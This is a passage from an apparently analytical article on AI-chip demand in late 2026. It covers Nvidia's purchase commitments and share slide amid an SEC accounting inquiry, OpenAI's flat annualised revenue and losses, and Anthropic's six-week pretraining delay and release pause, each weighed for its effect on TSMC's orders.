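They would last a much shorter time if Nvidia's sales grew as forecast. TSMC will receive only part of the money, since Nvidia also buys memory and pays other companies to assemble its systems, and higher memory prices may account for some of the $111 billion increase in Nvidia's obligations. Still, the increase is the clearest sign from a buyer that orders for 2027 were growing after the October sell-off, because a company would not normally add so much to its obligations if it expected its customers to run out of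 money.

It could still be wrong. Commitments mainly protect suppliers and move much of the risk to Nvidia, which had to write off inventory in 2022 after a far smaller mistake. If data-centre operators couldn't finance their purchases in 2027, TSMC would probably keep shipping for a while and Nvidia would be left with the chips. Nvidia would then cut its orders sharply until it had used up the excess.

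Nvidia also expected its gross margin to drop to between 71% and 72%. At the midpoint, the cost of its products would rise by about 27% in the January quarter, more than twice as fast as revenue. Some of that increase probably comes from starting up Vera Rubin, its new generation of AI systems, and some may come from higher memory prices. In either case, suppliers would receive a larger share of what Nvidia's customers spend.

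### Why Nvidia's shares fell anyway

Nvidia's shares lost $2.6 trillion in value in the seven weeks to 20 November, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). Sales had doubled in a year, so other factors were probably driving the share price.

The decline began with the general sell-off of AI shares. Nvidia's shares were already below their October record when Huang resigned (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO*, 2026). They then fell by more than 7% during trading on 12 November (Manfredi, *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). The resignation followed scrutiny of Huang's private life, and Nvidia's filing gave no reason. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive and presented the results five days later.

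The largest drop came on 20 November, when the shares fell 14% after Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. The inquiry was at an early stage and may not lead to charges. Reuters and the New York Times could not say exactly which issues the SEC was examining, but both pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. Nvidia had begun to classify customers by headquarters location instead of billing address, and Singapore disappeared from its breakdown. Sales billed through Singapore had reached $104 billion by then.

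None of this shows that customers wanted fewer chips. TSMC made and delivered the wafers regardless of how Nvidia classified its sales, and where a customer has its office doesn't change how many accelerators it bought. If the SEC found that Nvidia had misstated the amount or timing of its revenue, Nvidia's results would be weaker evidence of demand, but by early December nobody had reported such a finding.

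New US export rules, still in draft in November, could have a more direct effect by limiting Chinese cloud companies' access to advanced chips in data centres outside China. Nvidia's forecast excludes sales of data-centre processors to China but may include chips for foreign data centres that Chinese companies planned to rent. With supply short, other buyers would probably take many of those chips at first.

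### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI disputed that growth had slowed and said its revenue was growing rapidly.

News reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The gap between $70 billion and $50 billion is therefore a difference in accounting rather than lost business. However, the lack of growth since September could affect chip orders.

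Even that is less dramatic than it sounds. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Revenue at a flat annual rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter:

50 ÷ 4 = $12.5 billion

That is 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales grew during the summer and would then have stayed at the higher level. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend. Some of OpenAI's customers may also have moved to other developers, whose systems also run mostly on chips that TSMC makes.

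OpenAI's losses make slower growth more serious. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so on that measure it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. It can buy or rent chips on its planned scale only if investors and lenders cover the difference, which they do because they expect its revenue to grow. If revenue stayed flat into 2027, OpenAI would find it harder to raise money, and deals such as the $50 billion of debt that Broadcom had discussed for OpenAI's custom chips might also become harder to arrange.

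This would not reduce TSMC's sales in the fourth quarter of 2026. The first orders at risk would be those for data centres that OpenAI and its partners hadn't yet financed. Nvidia and Broadcom order from TSMC well in advance, so TSMC could see cuts in their plans before the slowdown appeared in its accounts.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, needs a very large cluster of chips. Amodei said Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models act as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

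Amodei gave safety, not cost, as the reason for the delay, so it was not a sign of financial strain. It was also too short to affect TSMC's orders much. Turning finished wafers into a working cluster takes months, so chips for a run in January had left TSMC's factories long before Amodei's announcement. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and could use any spare computing power to serve customers.

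Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable systems, until its filters against misuse improved. This could matter more than its other decision. If the pause lasted many months, Anthropic might earn less from new models and have less to spend on chips, though it would still need chips to run the models already on sale.

Anthropic was also raising money by filing to sell shares to the public. The filing showed that Google had an option to invest $10 billion in the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, so Google would be funding a customer for its own chips, much as Nvidia and Broadcom had been doing. A successful share sale would let Anthropic pay for more computing power without borrowing. Investors who doubt that AI spending will earn a return could make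 that sale harder, and whether they buy would affect Anthropic's future chip orders far more than a six-week delay.
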